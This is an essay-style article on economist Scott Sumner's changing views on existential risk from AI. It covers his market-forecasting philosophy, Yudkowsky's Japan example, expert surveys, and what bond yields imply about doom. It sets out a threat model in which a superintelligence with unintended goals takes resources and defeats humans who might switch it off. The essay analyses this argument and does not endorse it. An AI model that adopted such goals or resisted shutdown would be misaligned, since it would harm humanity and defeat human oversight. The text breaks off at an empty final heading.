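# Scott Sumner on existential risk from AI

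## Scott Sumner, market forecasts and the argument for AI doom

Scott Sumner is an American monetary economist and blogger who argues that market prices are the best available forecasts. Since 2017 he has occasionally written about existential risk from artificial intelligence, the risk that advanced AI drives humanity extinct or permanently and drastically ruins its prospects. Econlib's *Scott Sumner*, an index of his blog posts, lists a March 2017 post titled "I'm becoming increasingly worried about AI". By 2025 he was defending in a debate a low P(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. "AI doomer" is an informal, often disparaging name for someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill or disempower humanity. The best-known person with that label is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher who also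 admired Sumner's work on central banks.

### Career and market monetarism

Sumner taught for many years at Bentley University in Massachusetts. He nearly lost the job before tenure, did his best research at an age when most academics slow down, and found his largest audience as a blogger in his 50s and 60s, according to the introduction to *Scott Sumner on Monetary Rules, Blooming Late, and the Death of Cinema*, a December 2024 interview on Conversations with Tyler. His early research was on the Great Depression, and for it he read years of the *New York Times* from the 1920s and 1930s. He told his interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, that the newspaper's readers did not realize how much the Nazi Party's rise would change. Experts expected Hitler to moderate his views as he neared power.

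He started his blog, The Money Illusion, in February 2009, during a severe recession. That September, a contributor to Cato Unbound's *Explanation vs. Prescription* (2009) wrote that prominent macroeconomists of nearly every school were paying attention to it. He later took a post at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University. The center's *Scott Sumner* profile now gives him emeritus titles at both Mercatus and Bentley. He also wrote for EconLog, the blog of the economics site Econlib, until August 2025, and he has a Substack newsletter, The Pursuit of Happiness.

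Sumner leads a school of thought called market monetarism, which focuses on nominal GDP, the dollar value of everything an economy produces in a year, not adjusted for inflation. Wage agreements and debts are also fixed in dollars, so when nominal GDP falls below what people expected, they have less income to pay them. Sumner argues that most of the 2008 financial crisis happened because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, let expected nominal GDP drop, whereas most accounts start with bad mortgages and failing banks. He told Cowen that events in the Depression followed the same order, since it began in late 1929 and American banks got into serious trouble only more than a year later.

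His remedy is for the central bank to keep nominal GDP on a steady path and make up any shortfall afterwards. Sumner (2024) argued in *An Effective Monetary Policy with Nominal GDP Level Targeting* that this would stabilize the labor market and the financial system while inflation still averaged close to 2 percent.

### Market prices as forecasts

The "market" in market monetarism comes from the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that asset prices already reflect publicly available information and are therefore hard to beat as forecasts. If public information showed that a share now at $100 would be worth $110 next week, traders would buy it at once and push the price up until the easy profit was gone. A person who disagrees with the market price therefore needs some reason to think that he knows better than everyone with money at stake.

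Sumner applies this unusually strictly. Econlib (2009) quoted his maxim, "Good economists don't make predictions, they infer market predictions". In another passage Econlib reprinted, he said that when he read other macroeconomists, he had trouble taking them seriously once they made a claim at odds with efficient markets.

Sumner and his allies repeatedly cite the example of September 2008. The gap between the yields on ordinary US government bonds and on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with inflation, gives a rough market forecast of inflation. On September 16, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Fed held its interest rate at 2 percent and hinted that inflation might run above target. TIPS prices pointed the other way. According to a post at Econlib, the market was right and the Fed was completely wrong. One episode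 proves little about forecasting in general, though this mistake was costly. In a comment at Econlib (2021), Sumner asked why economists scoff at a fund manager who claims to forecast Apple's share price better than the market, yet suppose that central bankers can do it with inflation.

He therefore wants traders to do the forecasting. *A Market-Driven Nominal GDP Targeting Regime* (Sumner 2013) explains how this would work. The central bank picks a goal, say growth in nominal GDP of 3 to 5 percent a year. A futures market lets people bet on what nominal GDP will be in twelve months. The supply of base money (cash plus the reserves that banks hold at the Fed) then adjusts until traders expect nominal GDP to meet the goal. Economists have to agree on what a good outcome is, but they don't have to agree on a model of the economy, and Sumner doubts that they ever will.

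In a later version, which he described at Econlib, the central bank starts by offering to sell contracts at 6 percent growth and to buy them at 2 percent. A trader who expects 7 percent growth can expect to profit by buying from the bank, and a rush of such buyers is a warning that money is too loose. The next year the bank narrows the band to 5.9 and 2.1 percent, and it continues narrowing it in later years. A small trial market opened in 2017 on the forecasting site Hypermind. According to the Mercatus Center, the traders' estimate of growth over the following year rose slowly from 3.3 to 4.8 percent.

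Sumner accepts that markets can fail. In a 2009 comment at Econlib, he called the 1987 stock market crash perhaps the best argument he had ever seen against the efficient market hypothesis, and said the 2006 housing bubble also looked like inefficiency to him. He still kept the hypothesis as a baseline.

Most questions have no market, and extinction by AI is awkward to bet on. Sumner wrote at Econlib in May 2016 that if a question has no market, one should go by what the best-qualified experts agree on. *You can't have it both ways*, from the same month, explains how this fits with his habit of arguing against the consensus. He thinks a wise person holds two levels of belief. One is the view from inside, which comes from one's own research and which one should report honestly, since the experts need independent opinions to weigh. The other is the view from 20,000 miles out in space, where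 it is plain that one is nothing special and that the consensus is the better forecast. A reader asked what he would do as head of the Fed if he could secretly overrule colleagues who were about to repeat the mistakes of 2008. Sumner answered that he would defer to them, because anything else would be irresponsible.

Readers objected to this. One argued that a man who runs a hedge fund but tells his mother to buy index funds has shown which of his two beliefs he really holds. Sumner replied that the two beliefs do not compete and that there is no fact about what he "really" believes. The economist Bryan Caplan, who has a long record of winning public bets, raised a more practical objection. Sumner had explained that record by saying that Caplan takes the side a betting market would favor if one existed. Caplan answered that this was circular, because it doesn't explain how he works out what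 the odds in a nonexistent market would be. The problem is worse for AI risk, because the experts who might stand in for the market disagree with one another.

There is also a limit on what prices can reveal even where they exist, and Sumner pointed it out himself. In 2016 a reader asked whether calm markets meant that a Trump presidency would do the world no great harm. Probably, said Sumner, but he added that a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war that wiped out the stock market would not noticeably affect stock prices and "would still be a big concern". The arithmetic is simple: a 1 percent chance of losing everything takes about 1 percent off a share's value, and share prices move that much on an ordinary day. (Economists who look for AI risk in market prices have mostly turned to interest rates instead.)

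### Yudkowsky and the Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky came to these ideas as a reader of economics blogs. He wrote an imaginary dialogue with a central banker who keeps missing his inflation target and insisting that his staff know better than the TIPS market. In 2017, Sumner wrote at Econlib that it was probably the best single introduction to market monetarism on any blog, and he credited Yudkowsky with a rare ability to get to the heart of an issue.

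That same year, Yudkowsky published *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book about when a person may reasonably trust his own judgment over that of established institutions. Its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (Yudkowsky, 2017), opens with the example of Japan, whose monetary policy he had once called "utterly deranged" in a footnote because the central bank was not creating enough money. A friend asked how he could know. Japan had an aging population, few women in paid work and heavy regulation, any of which might explain a slump, and the Bank of Japan employed experts.

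Yudkowsky's answer is that errors can persist when nobody can profit from correcting them. He does not think he can beat the stock market, because anyone who spots an error there can make a fortune by correcting it. But the Bank of Japan's governors earn no bonus when the economy grows, and an outsider who sees the bank's mistake can't profit by betting against Japanese shares, since investors have seen it too and prices already reflect it. So an error worth "trillions of dollars" could remain visible and uncorrected for years, and a layman could find it by working out which bloggers to believe. He named Sumner as one of those bloggers.

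This is efficient-market reasoning, and Sumner would accept the part about stock prices. He and Yudkowsky disagree about what to do where there is no market. Yudkowsky checks whether anyone has both the incentive and the power to fix an error, and if nobody does, he feels free to trust his own reading of the arguments. Sumner argues for his own view but would follow the majority of economists if he were put in charge of policy. By that rule, even Sumner should have been less confident in his monetary views than Yudkowsky was.

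In early 2013 the Bank of Japan, under its new governor Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reported that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) promptly grew by 2.3 percent after a downward trend. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and did not find this reversal. Real GDP had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop in the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0 percent in 2013, with no clear break in the trend afterwards, and inflation did not settle at the 2 percent target. Barnett objected only to Yudkowsky's use of Japan as proof that he could outguess the experts, not to Sumner's general view of monetary policy.

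Sumner took a position between Yudkowsky's and Barnett's. He was sure that the new policy had raised Japan's real GDP, but "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive to him. Money is neutral in the long run, he argued, because wages and prices adjust, so a looser policy doesn't change real output. But he saw substantial evidence of a short-run gain. Japanese stocks had risen as though investors expected growth, and unemployment had fallen well below its level in the small boom of 2006, while growth in the working-age population was slowing sharply. He thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong.

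An early estimate by the economists Hausman and Wieland fits this middle position. They estimated that the new government's policies, including monetary expansion, added 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points to growth in 2013. They also found that growth averaged 0.8 percent a year from 1993 to 2012, which is poor but not a decline. Japan's economy was then worth about $5 trillion a year, so the extra output was roughly $45 billion to $85 billion annually. A loss of even $2 trillion would require output to stay 4 percent below its potential for ten years, and the neutrality of money makes it hard to blame so long a gap on the central bank alone. Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the direction of the error but far off about its size.

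The example matters beyond Japan because Yudkowsky compared it to his own field. He wrote in the same chapter that before 2015, plenty of people were working to make AI more capable and almost nobody was working on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals or values that its makers intend. He rejected the argument that if there were useful work to do on alignment, academics would already have been doing it.

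### Yudkowsky's argument for doom

The fullest popular statement of Yudkowsky's position is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "It" is a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The title's claim applies to any superintelligence built with methods like today's, and the argument for it has four steps.

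1. Engineers can build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares treat intelligence as skill at predicting the world and steering it toward some outcome, and they know of no law that puts the ceiling at the human brain. Transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire a few hundred times at most. A trained program can also be copied, which a trained scientist cannot. They do not claim to know the date.

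2. Intelligence does not bring good goals with it. This is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012: almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky had illustrated it in 2008 with a parable about a species that cares above all about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size, which turn out to be the prime numbers. Some of them assume that a clever enough machine would naturally build correct heaps. A human reader can see that it might understand perfectly well which heaps they approve of and have no wish to build any. Sumner came to dispute this step in 2025 and 2026.

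3. Current training does not reliably instil the goal that the makers intend. Nobody writes a modern AI's goals into it line by line. Developers adjust billions of numbers, automatically, until the system's outputs score well, and many different inner goals could produce the same good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweetness because sugar carried energy. Humans went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them at all. A goal that matched the target in the old environment came apart from it in a new one.

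4. A superintelligence with other goals would defeat us. It need not hate anyone. Nearly any goal goes better with more energy and material, and humans use both and might also switch the machine off or build a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot say how it would win, but they don't think they need to. A beginner who sits down against a top chess program cannot predict its moves and can still predict the result.

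The second step is only that a superintelligence could have indifferent or hostile goals; it could also have kind ones. The argument relies on the third step to make doom likely, and much of the criticism has focused on that step. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected to the comparison with evolution. They argued that developers can read and change every number in their systems, whereas evolution had no way to examine a brain or correct a particular thought.

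Another dispute concerns how many attempts humanity gets at alignment. Yudkowsky holds that it has to work the first time anyone builds an AI strong enough to take over, since nobody will be left to learn from a failure. In a 2022 reply to him, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano granted that there may be only one such critical try but argued that researchers can learn from experiments on weaker systems before it. This seems right, but how much they can learn depends on whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones, which Yudkowsky doubts.

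The argument needs all four steps, so its probability is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps being true. Someone who gives every step 70 percent gets 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. Yudkowsky has objected that people who split a forecast into many stages tend to give each stage too low a probability, and can make almost anything look improbable. Still, a skeptic needs strong doubts about only one step. Someone who gives the second step a 5 percent chance cannot put the probability of doom by this route above 5 percent, whatever he thinks of the other three.

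## 2017: expert disagreement as a reason to worry

Sumner wrote "I'm becoming increasingly worried about AI" in March 2017 in reply to Bryan Caplan, the economist with the long record of winning bets. Sean Illing, a journalist at Vox, had asked 17 scientists, engineers and social scientists *How worried should we be about artificial intelligence?* Caplan answered that AI is no scarier than the humans behind it, because its creators design it to serve their interests, much as people have bred domesticated animals to do. AI in North Korean hands scared him the way North Korean missiles did, but he called stories in which machines turn on mankind "just paranoid".

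In a reply to Yudkowsky a year earlier, Caplan (2016) had agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but he was relying on the people who design them. One commenter on Sumner's Econlib post mocked this. If programmers always got the behavior they intended, he wrote, nobody would object to a law banning AI researchers from coding after their first bug, yet such a law would soon leave no AI researchers. Sumner was willing to suppose that AI does what people tell it to do, but he worried about the people giving the instructions.

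### The future Unabomber

Sumner wrote that some humans are extremely bad, and gave the example of the Unabomber, an American terrorist who thought the Industrial Revolution was a mistake and killed three people with homemade bombs. He imagined a successor in the age of AI who believed that humans threatened the natural world.

Governments control the missiles in Caplan's comparison, and the threat of retaliation can deter even a very bad government. (Sumner was more afraid of a nuclear bomb smuggled into New York in a bale of marijuana.) But that threat wouldn't deter a man who wants to save the animals by getting rid of mankind and will gladly die doing it. The comparison therefore left Sumner more frightened of AI than before. He asked whether the plan was to let only governments use AI, or whether everyone was assuming that it could never become a weapon of mass destruction.

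Rough arithmetic supports Sumner. Nine governments have nuclear weapons, and each has a country to lose. If a new technology gave every person on Earth that kind of power, and only one in 100 million wanted to use it on everybody else, there would still be about 80 such people. The weak point is the assumption that a technology would give everyone that power. A reader, Mike Sandifer, expected the defenders to have AI as well, in an arms race like the one between software developers and hackers. Sumner replied that he didn't know enough about the technology to have a specific fear, but had a general fear of new and potentially very powerful technologies. He said humans had been "incredibly lucky" that nuclear weapons are difficult to make, and might not be so lucky next time.

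He also did not trust anyone who said that AI could never become so dangerous. A biotechnology professor had once told him that cloning a human was impossible and always would be, because humans are far too complex. Within two years scientists had cloned a sheep, which weakened the professor's argument from complexity, although it did not show that humans could be cloned. His other example was the physicist David Deutsch, who came up with the idea of quantum computers in 1985 but doubted that anyone could build one. Deutsch had assumed that nobody would ever manipulate a single atom the way he later saw experimenters at Oxford do routinely.

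Sumner picked two predictions that failed and did not count the ones that held up, so his examples can't show how often scientists are wrong about what is impossible. The Deutsch case still matters, because he understood the theory as well as anyone. Sumner's next point, that physicists cannot agree on whether a quantum computer works by using parallel universes, is weaker. He compared this to not knowing in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb would destroy a building, a city or the planet. But physicists who disagree about parallel universes mostly agree on what a quantum computer will do, whereas his imaginary bomb-makers didn't know what their bomb would do. Sumner added that he was too ignorant to judge whether quantum computers posed any threat.

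### What a split between experts implies

Sumner made his main argument at the end of the post. Journalists could compile a long list of very smart people who were not worried about AI and another of very smart people who saw it as an existential threat. This reminded him of economics, where experts disagree about the minimum wage and the budget deficit. He knew his own field well enough to say that they disagree because economists "simply don't know enough to know who's right". If the same was true of AI, he was very worried.

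He then said that the optimists should try to convince the experts who were worried, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, rather than ignorant people like him. "I'm not going to be reassured until those guys are reassured", he wrote. Any reader who wanted to change his mind also had to explain why the same argument had failed to persuade people much better informed than he was. He said that he was not opposed to AI and only wanted people to take the threat seriously, and that he was not competent to say what to do about it.

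Sumner gave no figures, but invented ones show how the argument works. Suppose half the experts put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, the other half put it at 20 percent, and an outsider cannot tell which half knows better. If he weights them equally, his own estimate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 20, or about 10 percent. If he is 90 percent confident in the optimists, it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 20, or about 2 percent. To get below 1 percent, he has to be more than 95 percent sure that the optimists are right, which is a lot of confidence for someone who says he knows nothing about the subject.

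Another way to combine the two opinions is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to the very low estimate. Odds of 1 to 999 and 1 to 4 combine to about 1 to 63, or 1.6 percent, which is still far too high a chance of human extinction to ignore. One of Sumner's readers mentioned a stricter standard. The writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed the physicist Arthur Compton in 1959, reported that the leaders of the atomic bomb project had agreed to stop if they calculated a chance of destroying the Earth above three in a million. Even the optimists' estimate of 0.1 percent is more than 300 times that limit.

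Real experts disagree at least as much as the invented ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists several prominent figures' published estimates of the risk, including those of two people who shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. Yann LeCun's estimate is below 0.01 percent and Yoshua Bengio's is 20 percent.

However, the outsider's number is large because some well-informed people give a high estimate and he has no good grounds for dismissing them, not because the experts disagree. Their opponents' low estimates reduce his number, but not by enough to remove the worry. If every expert said 10 percent, he would also say 10 percent and have just as much reason to worry. Economists have disagreed about the minimum wage for decades, but their disagreement doesn't make people fear human extinction, because neither side expects it.

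Sumner's test for reassurance is harder to defend because it gives the most worried people a veto. If Bostrom never changed his mind, Sumner could never relax, however many others changed theirs. Giving worried people some extra weight makes sense when a mistake in one direction is so much worse, but almost every powerful technology has a few learned opponents who will never be persuaded. A fairer test would be whether worried experts tend to become less worried as they learn more.

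Expert disagreement could also be comforting. While physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear weapon. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this point in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book. They accept that an immature field is usually safe, because engineers can't build powerful things that they don't understand. They think AI is an exception, since companies grow their systems by training and can make them more capable every year without knowing how they work inside. Sumner's argument lacked this explanation of how people who knew so little could build something so dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that the disagreement doesn't prove their thesis, and they tell readers to judge the arguments for themselves, which Sumner had ruled out in his own case.

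### Who counts as an expert

Several readers objected to the list of worried experts. It had a physicist, a philosopher and two technologists who, according to a reader named Gordon, had not worked extensively on AI. The list reminded him of the Year 2000 computer bug. As he remembered it, the alarm came from computer experts who knew a moderate amount, while the programmers who had written code that handled dates were mostly calm. He said he would worry when people working in AI did.

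Sumner was not persuaded, replying that people working in AI would be unworried "even if there were hidden dangers". Evidence should change a person's mind only if it is more likely on one view than on the other. Suppose that AI workers would be calm with 90 percent probability if AI were safe and 80 percent probability if it were dangerous. An outsider who had put the chance of danger at 10 percent should lower it only to 9 percent after learning that they were calm. The next day Sumner gave another reason for listening to outsiders. He thought a specialist concentrates on what is hard to do right now, whereas a generalist is more likely to ask where the technology may go in a few hundred years.

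This is a reasonable answer, but he and his critics both assumed that AI researchers were calm, and many were not. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, had already collected statements of concern from established people in the field, such as David McAllester, a machine learning professor in Chicago. Researchers had also argued in public about what their colleagues believed. Oren Etzioni, a well-known AI researcher, surveyed others in the field and announced that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. MIT Technology Review published a reply headlined *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

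Much better evidence is now available. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran a large survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. She and her colleagues published the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked each participant one of three questions about extinction. The broadest asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Another asked only about disasters caused by human inability to control AI, and the third set a limit of 100 years.

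*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarizes the 1,321 answers to the broadest question. The median was 5 percent, the mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. A minority of very high answers pulled the mean well above the median. The mean is the right figure for an outsider who doesn't know which respondent to believe and gives them all equal weight. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of the researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

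So Gordon's condition has been met, at least in part, because many people who work in AI are worried. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that there is a real risk of AI progress outrunning anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. If an outsider expected insiders to be calm, he should learn a good deal more from their worry than he would have from their calm.

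AI researchers may not be the right people to ask. They know how to build the systems, but few have any training in forecasting. Kauk notes that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, differ from specialists on extinction risk by roughly a factor of ten. The superforecasters are less worried, and an economist who trusts betting odds might well prefer their estimates.

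The researchers may also disagree for a different reason than economists do. Economists on opposite sides of the minimum wage debate have generally read each other's work, but many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, according to a survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Some of the split may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the arguments, and reading them could reduce it. That weakens Sumner's inference that a divided field must lack the knowledge to settle the question, though the survey doesn't show whether reading the arguments would raise or lower estimates of the risk.

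### Misuse, takeover and biotechnology

When a reader argued that an AI would first have to decide it wanted to injure people, Sumner told him to read the post and not just its title. He said that somebody could program an AI to hurt people, and that the post was "not about the sci-fi scenario where AI goes rogue".

This danger differs from the one in Yudkowsky's argument, where a superintelligence pursues goals of its own. Sumner's scenario doesn't depend on the orthogonality thesis or on any failure of training. Better alignment might even make the danger worse, if it produced a machine that faithfully carried out a terrorist's wishes. A person can fear misuse and still think a takeover unlikely, so Sumner's worry in 2017 need not contradict the low P(doom) he defended in 2025.

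Setting aside an AI takeover causes trouble for Sumner's appeal to authority. A reader named Joe W quoted Hawking, Musk and Gates to show that they feared the very takeover Sumner had set aside. If Sumner thought that idea was nuts, he shouldn't have given weight to their fears. Sumner didn't answer him. He had earlier told another reader that he was not afraid of AI "taking over", but that reader had argued that a takeover was nearly inevitable and might be wonderful, so Sumner may have meant either that he didn't expect one or that he wouldn't mind one. The broad question in the 2023 survey is more useful to him than his original list because it covers extinction by any route, including misuse.

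Sumner wrote twice in the comments under the post that biotech research worried him more than AI, partly because he knew more about it. A reader, mbka, shared the worry, arguing that an AI needs people to supply electricity and spare parts, while a microbe copies itself and needs no intelligence to do harm. mbka was thinking of gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population and which nobody could easily recall after a mistake.

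The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates appear in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), put the chance that an engineered pandemic causes human extinction within a century at about 1 in 30, against 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. That fits Sumner's remark that we are lucky nuclear weapons are hard to make. But Ord ranked AI higher still, at 1 in 10, mainly because of the takeover scenario that Sumner left out.

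The two technologies are also harder to separate than in 2017, since a capable AI might help someone design a pathogen. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts placed weapons and cyberattacks among the most important AI risks. They estimated that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Their examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

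## 2023 to 2026: the extinction warnings and what interest rates say about them

Six years after Sumner's post, far more people were giving the kind of warning he had taken seriously. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asking governments to impose the pause if the labs refused. Bengio, Musk and the AI researcher Stuart Russell signed, and more than 30,000 others eventually joined them. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later he argued in *Time* that governments should stop all large training runs indefinitely and be willing to bomb a rogue data center. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten quoted his call for allied nuclear powers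 to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent such runs.

In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It asked for no particular policy, which may be why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Gates signed too, so at least two of the four people whose reassurance Sumner had been waiting for in 2017, Musk and Gates, were still worried. Sumner was posting at EconLog every two or three days that spring, but he has no known comment on the letter, the article or the statement.

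A few months earlier, in January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had looked for the answer in the bond market, where Sumner looks for forecasts of inflation. They argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term real interest rates (the rates left after subtracting expected inflation) would be high if investors expected advanced AI soon, whether those investors thought it would make everyone rich or kill everyone.

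### Why doom and boom both raise interest rates

People lend money in order to spend more later. If they expect to be much richer later anyway, they have less reason to save, and if they expect to be dead, they have less reason still. Either way borrowers have to offer a higher rate to get the money. The usual approximation is

r ≈ ρ + h + γg

Here r is the real interest rate and ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future only because it is later. The extinction hazard, h, is the chance that humanity dies out in a given year if it has survived until then. Consumption grows at the rate g, and γ measures the curvature of utility, or how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, the benefit of another dollar falls to a half if γ = 1 and to a quarter if γ = 2.

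The formula comes from asking when a person is indifferent between spending a dollar today and lending it for a year. Lending returns 1 + r dollars. He will be alive to spend them with probability 1 − h, impatience divides their value by 1 + ρ, and his higher consumption divides it by (1 + g)^γ. He is indifferent when these exactly offset the interest:

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ / (1 − h)

For small numbers this is close to the sum above.

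Suppose that ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year. With no extinction hazard, r is 3 percent. A hazard of 5 percent a year raises it to 8 percent. Growth of 7 percent a year with no hazard also gives 8 percent, so an observer could not tell from a high rate alone whether it reflected extinction risk or fast growth.

Chow and his co-authors put the actual US 30-year real rate at only 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI (AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly wrong. They presented this as an outside view to consider alongside forecasts built from detailed models of AI progress. In 2025 the yield on 30-year TIPS was roughly 2.5 percent, well above the 2022 rate but still far below 8 percent.

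### How much doom a low rate can hide

A hazard of 5 percent a year is an extreme assumption, since it compounds to a 79 percent chance of extinction within 30 years. Most worried people expect a lower risk. In the same model, a 10 percent chance of extinction within the next 30 years adds only 0.35 percentage points to the 30-year rate. A 50 percent chance adds 2.3 points, and a 95 percent chance adds 10.

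So a rate of 1.6 or 2.5 percent is good evidence that investors as a group do not share Yudkowsky's near-certainty, at least over 30 years, but it is almost useless for distinguishing a P(doom) of 10 percent from one of zero. Sumner had made the same point about stocks and nuclear war in 2016, and using bonds instead of stocks helps less than one might hope. Rates have the same weakness as evidence of extreme growth, because a 10 percent chance of riches so vast that another dollar would be worthless also adds about 0.35 points to the rate.

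Long-term rates move by more than that for ordinary reasons. During 2022 the 30-year real rate rose by about two percentage points while the Fed was fighting inflation. Applied naively, the formula would turn that rise into an increase of about 45 percentage points in the chance of extinction, even though ChatGPT wasn't released until November 30. Government borrowing and aging populations also affect long-term rates. The formula doesn't fit very well even without AI, since the modest assumptions above give a rate of 3 percent, almost twice the actual rate in 2022.

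Some evidence supports the theory. Chow and colleagues turned the post into an academic paper in November 2023. In a later version, they compare countries and find that medium-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth and where growth turns out to be faster. Earlier studies, many using short-term rates, had found a modest or even negative relationship. The new result supports the γg part of the formula, but it doesn't show whether savers would respond to a fear of extinction in the way h requires.

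### Who collects on a bet on doom?

Traders who are right about a stock make money they can use to move prices further, but a person who is right about extinction does not. He can borrow $100,000 and spend it before the end, but that leaves him no money for a second trade, and his lenders lose nothing until everyone does. Interest rates therefore depend on what the average saver believes. If a few well-informed people know better, they have no obvious way to bring rates into line with what they know.

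This makes it harder to use bond prices as an argument against Yudkowsky. Hardly anyone could profit by correcting a market's estimate of extinction risk, so the estimate mostly fails his own test.

The one way to profit is to bet that other people will become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings. Suppose a trader sells short a 30-year inflation-protected bond that pays everything at the end, when its yield is 1.6 percent. If fear of AI then pushes the yield to 6.6 percent, the bond's price falls by about three quarters, and he profits by buying it back. He may have to wait many years for that fear to spread. An online commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* mentioned a "mouth-watering" cumulative return of 162 percent that advocates of the argument had said people could earn by betting on rising rates, but was not convinced that real rates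 were a better gauge of AI progress than the shares of chip companies.

Chip shares are closely tied to AI, but they are a worse measure of the fear of extinction than interest rates. Their price depends on future profits as well as on how much investors value future money, so it can rise sharply because AI sells well. Chip companies also supply the technology that people fear could cause extinction, so their share prices are an odd place to look for that fear.

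Another objection applies only to the boom. The formula assumes that people value an extra dollar less as they get richer, but this may not hold if growth brings new things to buy. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap antibiotic might have cured. More money would not have helped him, because nobody was selling the cure. People who expect AI to invent treatments they will badly want have a reason to save for them, and their saving holds interest rates down. Low rates are then compatible with a coming boom, but they are still hard to reconcile with a widespread expectation of doom, because people who expect to die soon have little reason to save for new products.

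### Bond yields when new models come out

Many things besides AI affect interest rates, so one approach is to look at short periods when the news was about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around the release of major AI models. In the first version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, yields on Treasury bonds, TIPS and corporate bonds fell. The July 2026 version extends the sample to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

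Yields fell again, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the drop lasted for about six weeks after the release. To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and measured yield changes around them. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the result was significant at the 5 percent level with a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release (p = 0.039), but not with a window of 30 (p = 0.132).

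They also split the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Around 17 releases, the typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer, and around the other 13 it moved further away. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress. This makes coincidence less likely, but under the simple argument yields should have risen, because faster progress would bring either the boom or the doom forward.

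In a simple version of the theory with γ = 2, the average release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or an economy without scarcity) by 0.098 points. These effects can't be lasting and add up from one release to the next. Thirty cuts of 0.098 points would total 2.9 points, and investors are unlikely to have thought an extreme outcome that probable when the real rate started at 1.6 percent. Thirty cuts to expected growth would total 1.5 points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth.

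Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations for the fall in yields. AI may shift income toward wealthy people who save a lot, and their demand for safe bonds would lower yields even as the economy grew faster. Or good news about AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt look safer. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) finds that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download. A sample of closed models may therefore exaggerate the effect of AI news in general. Investors seem to react to AI, but nobody has shown that they are reacting to a change in the risk of extinction.

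### "Never reason from a price change"

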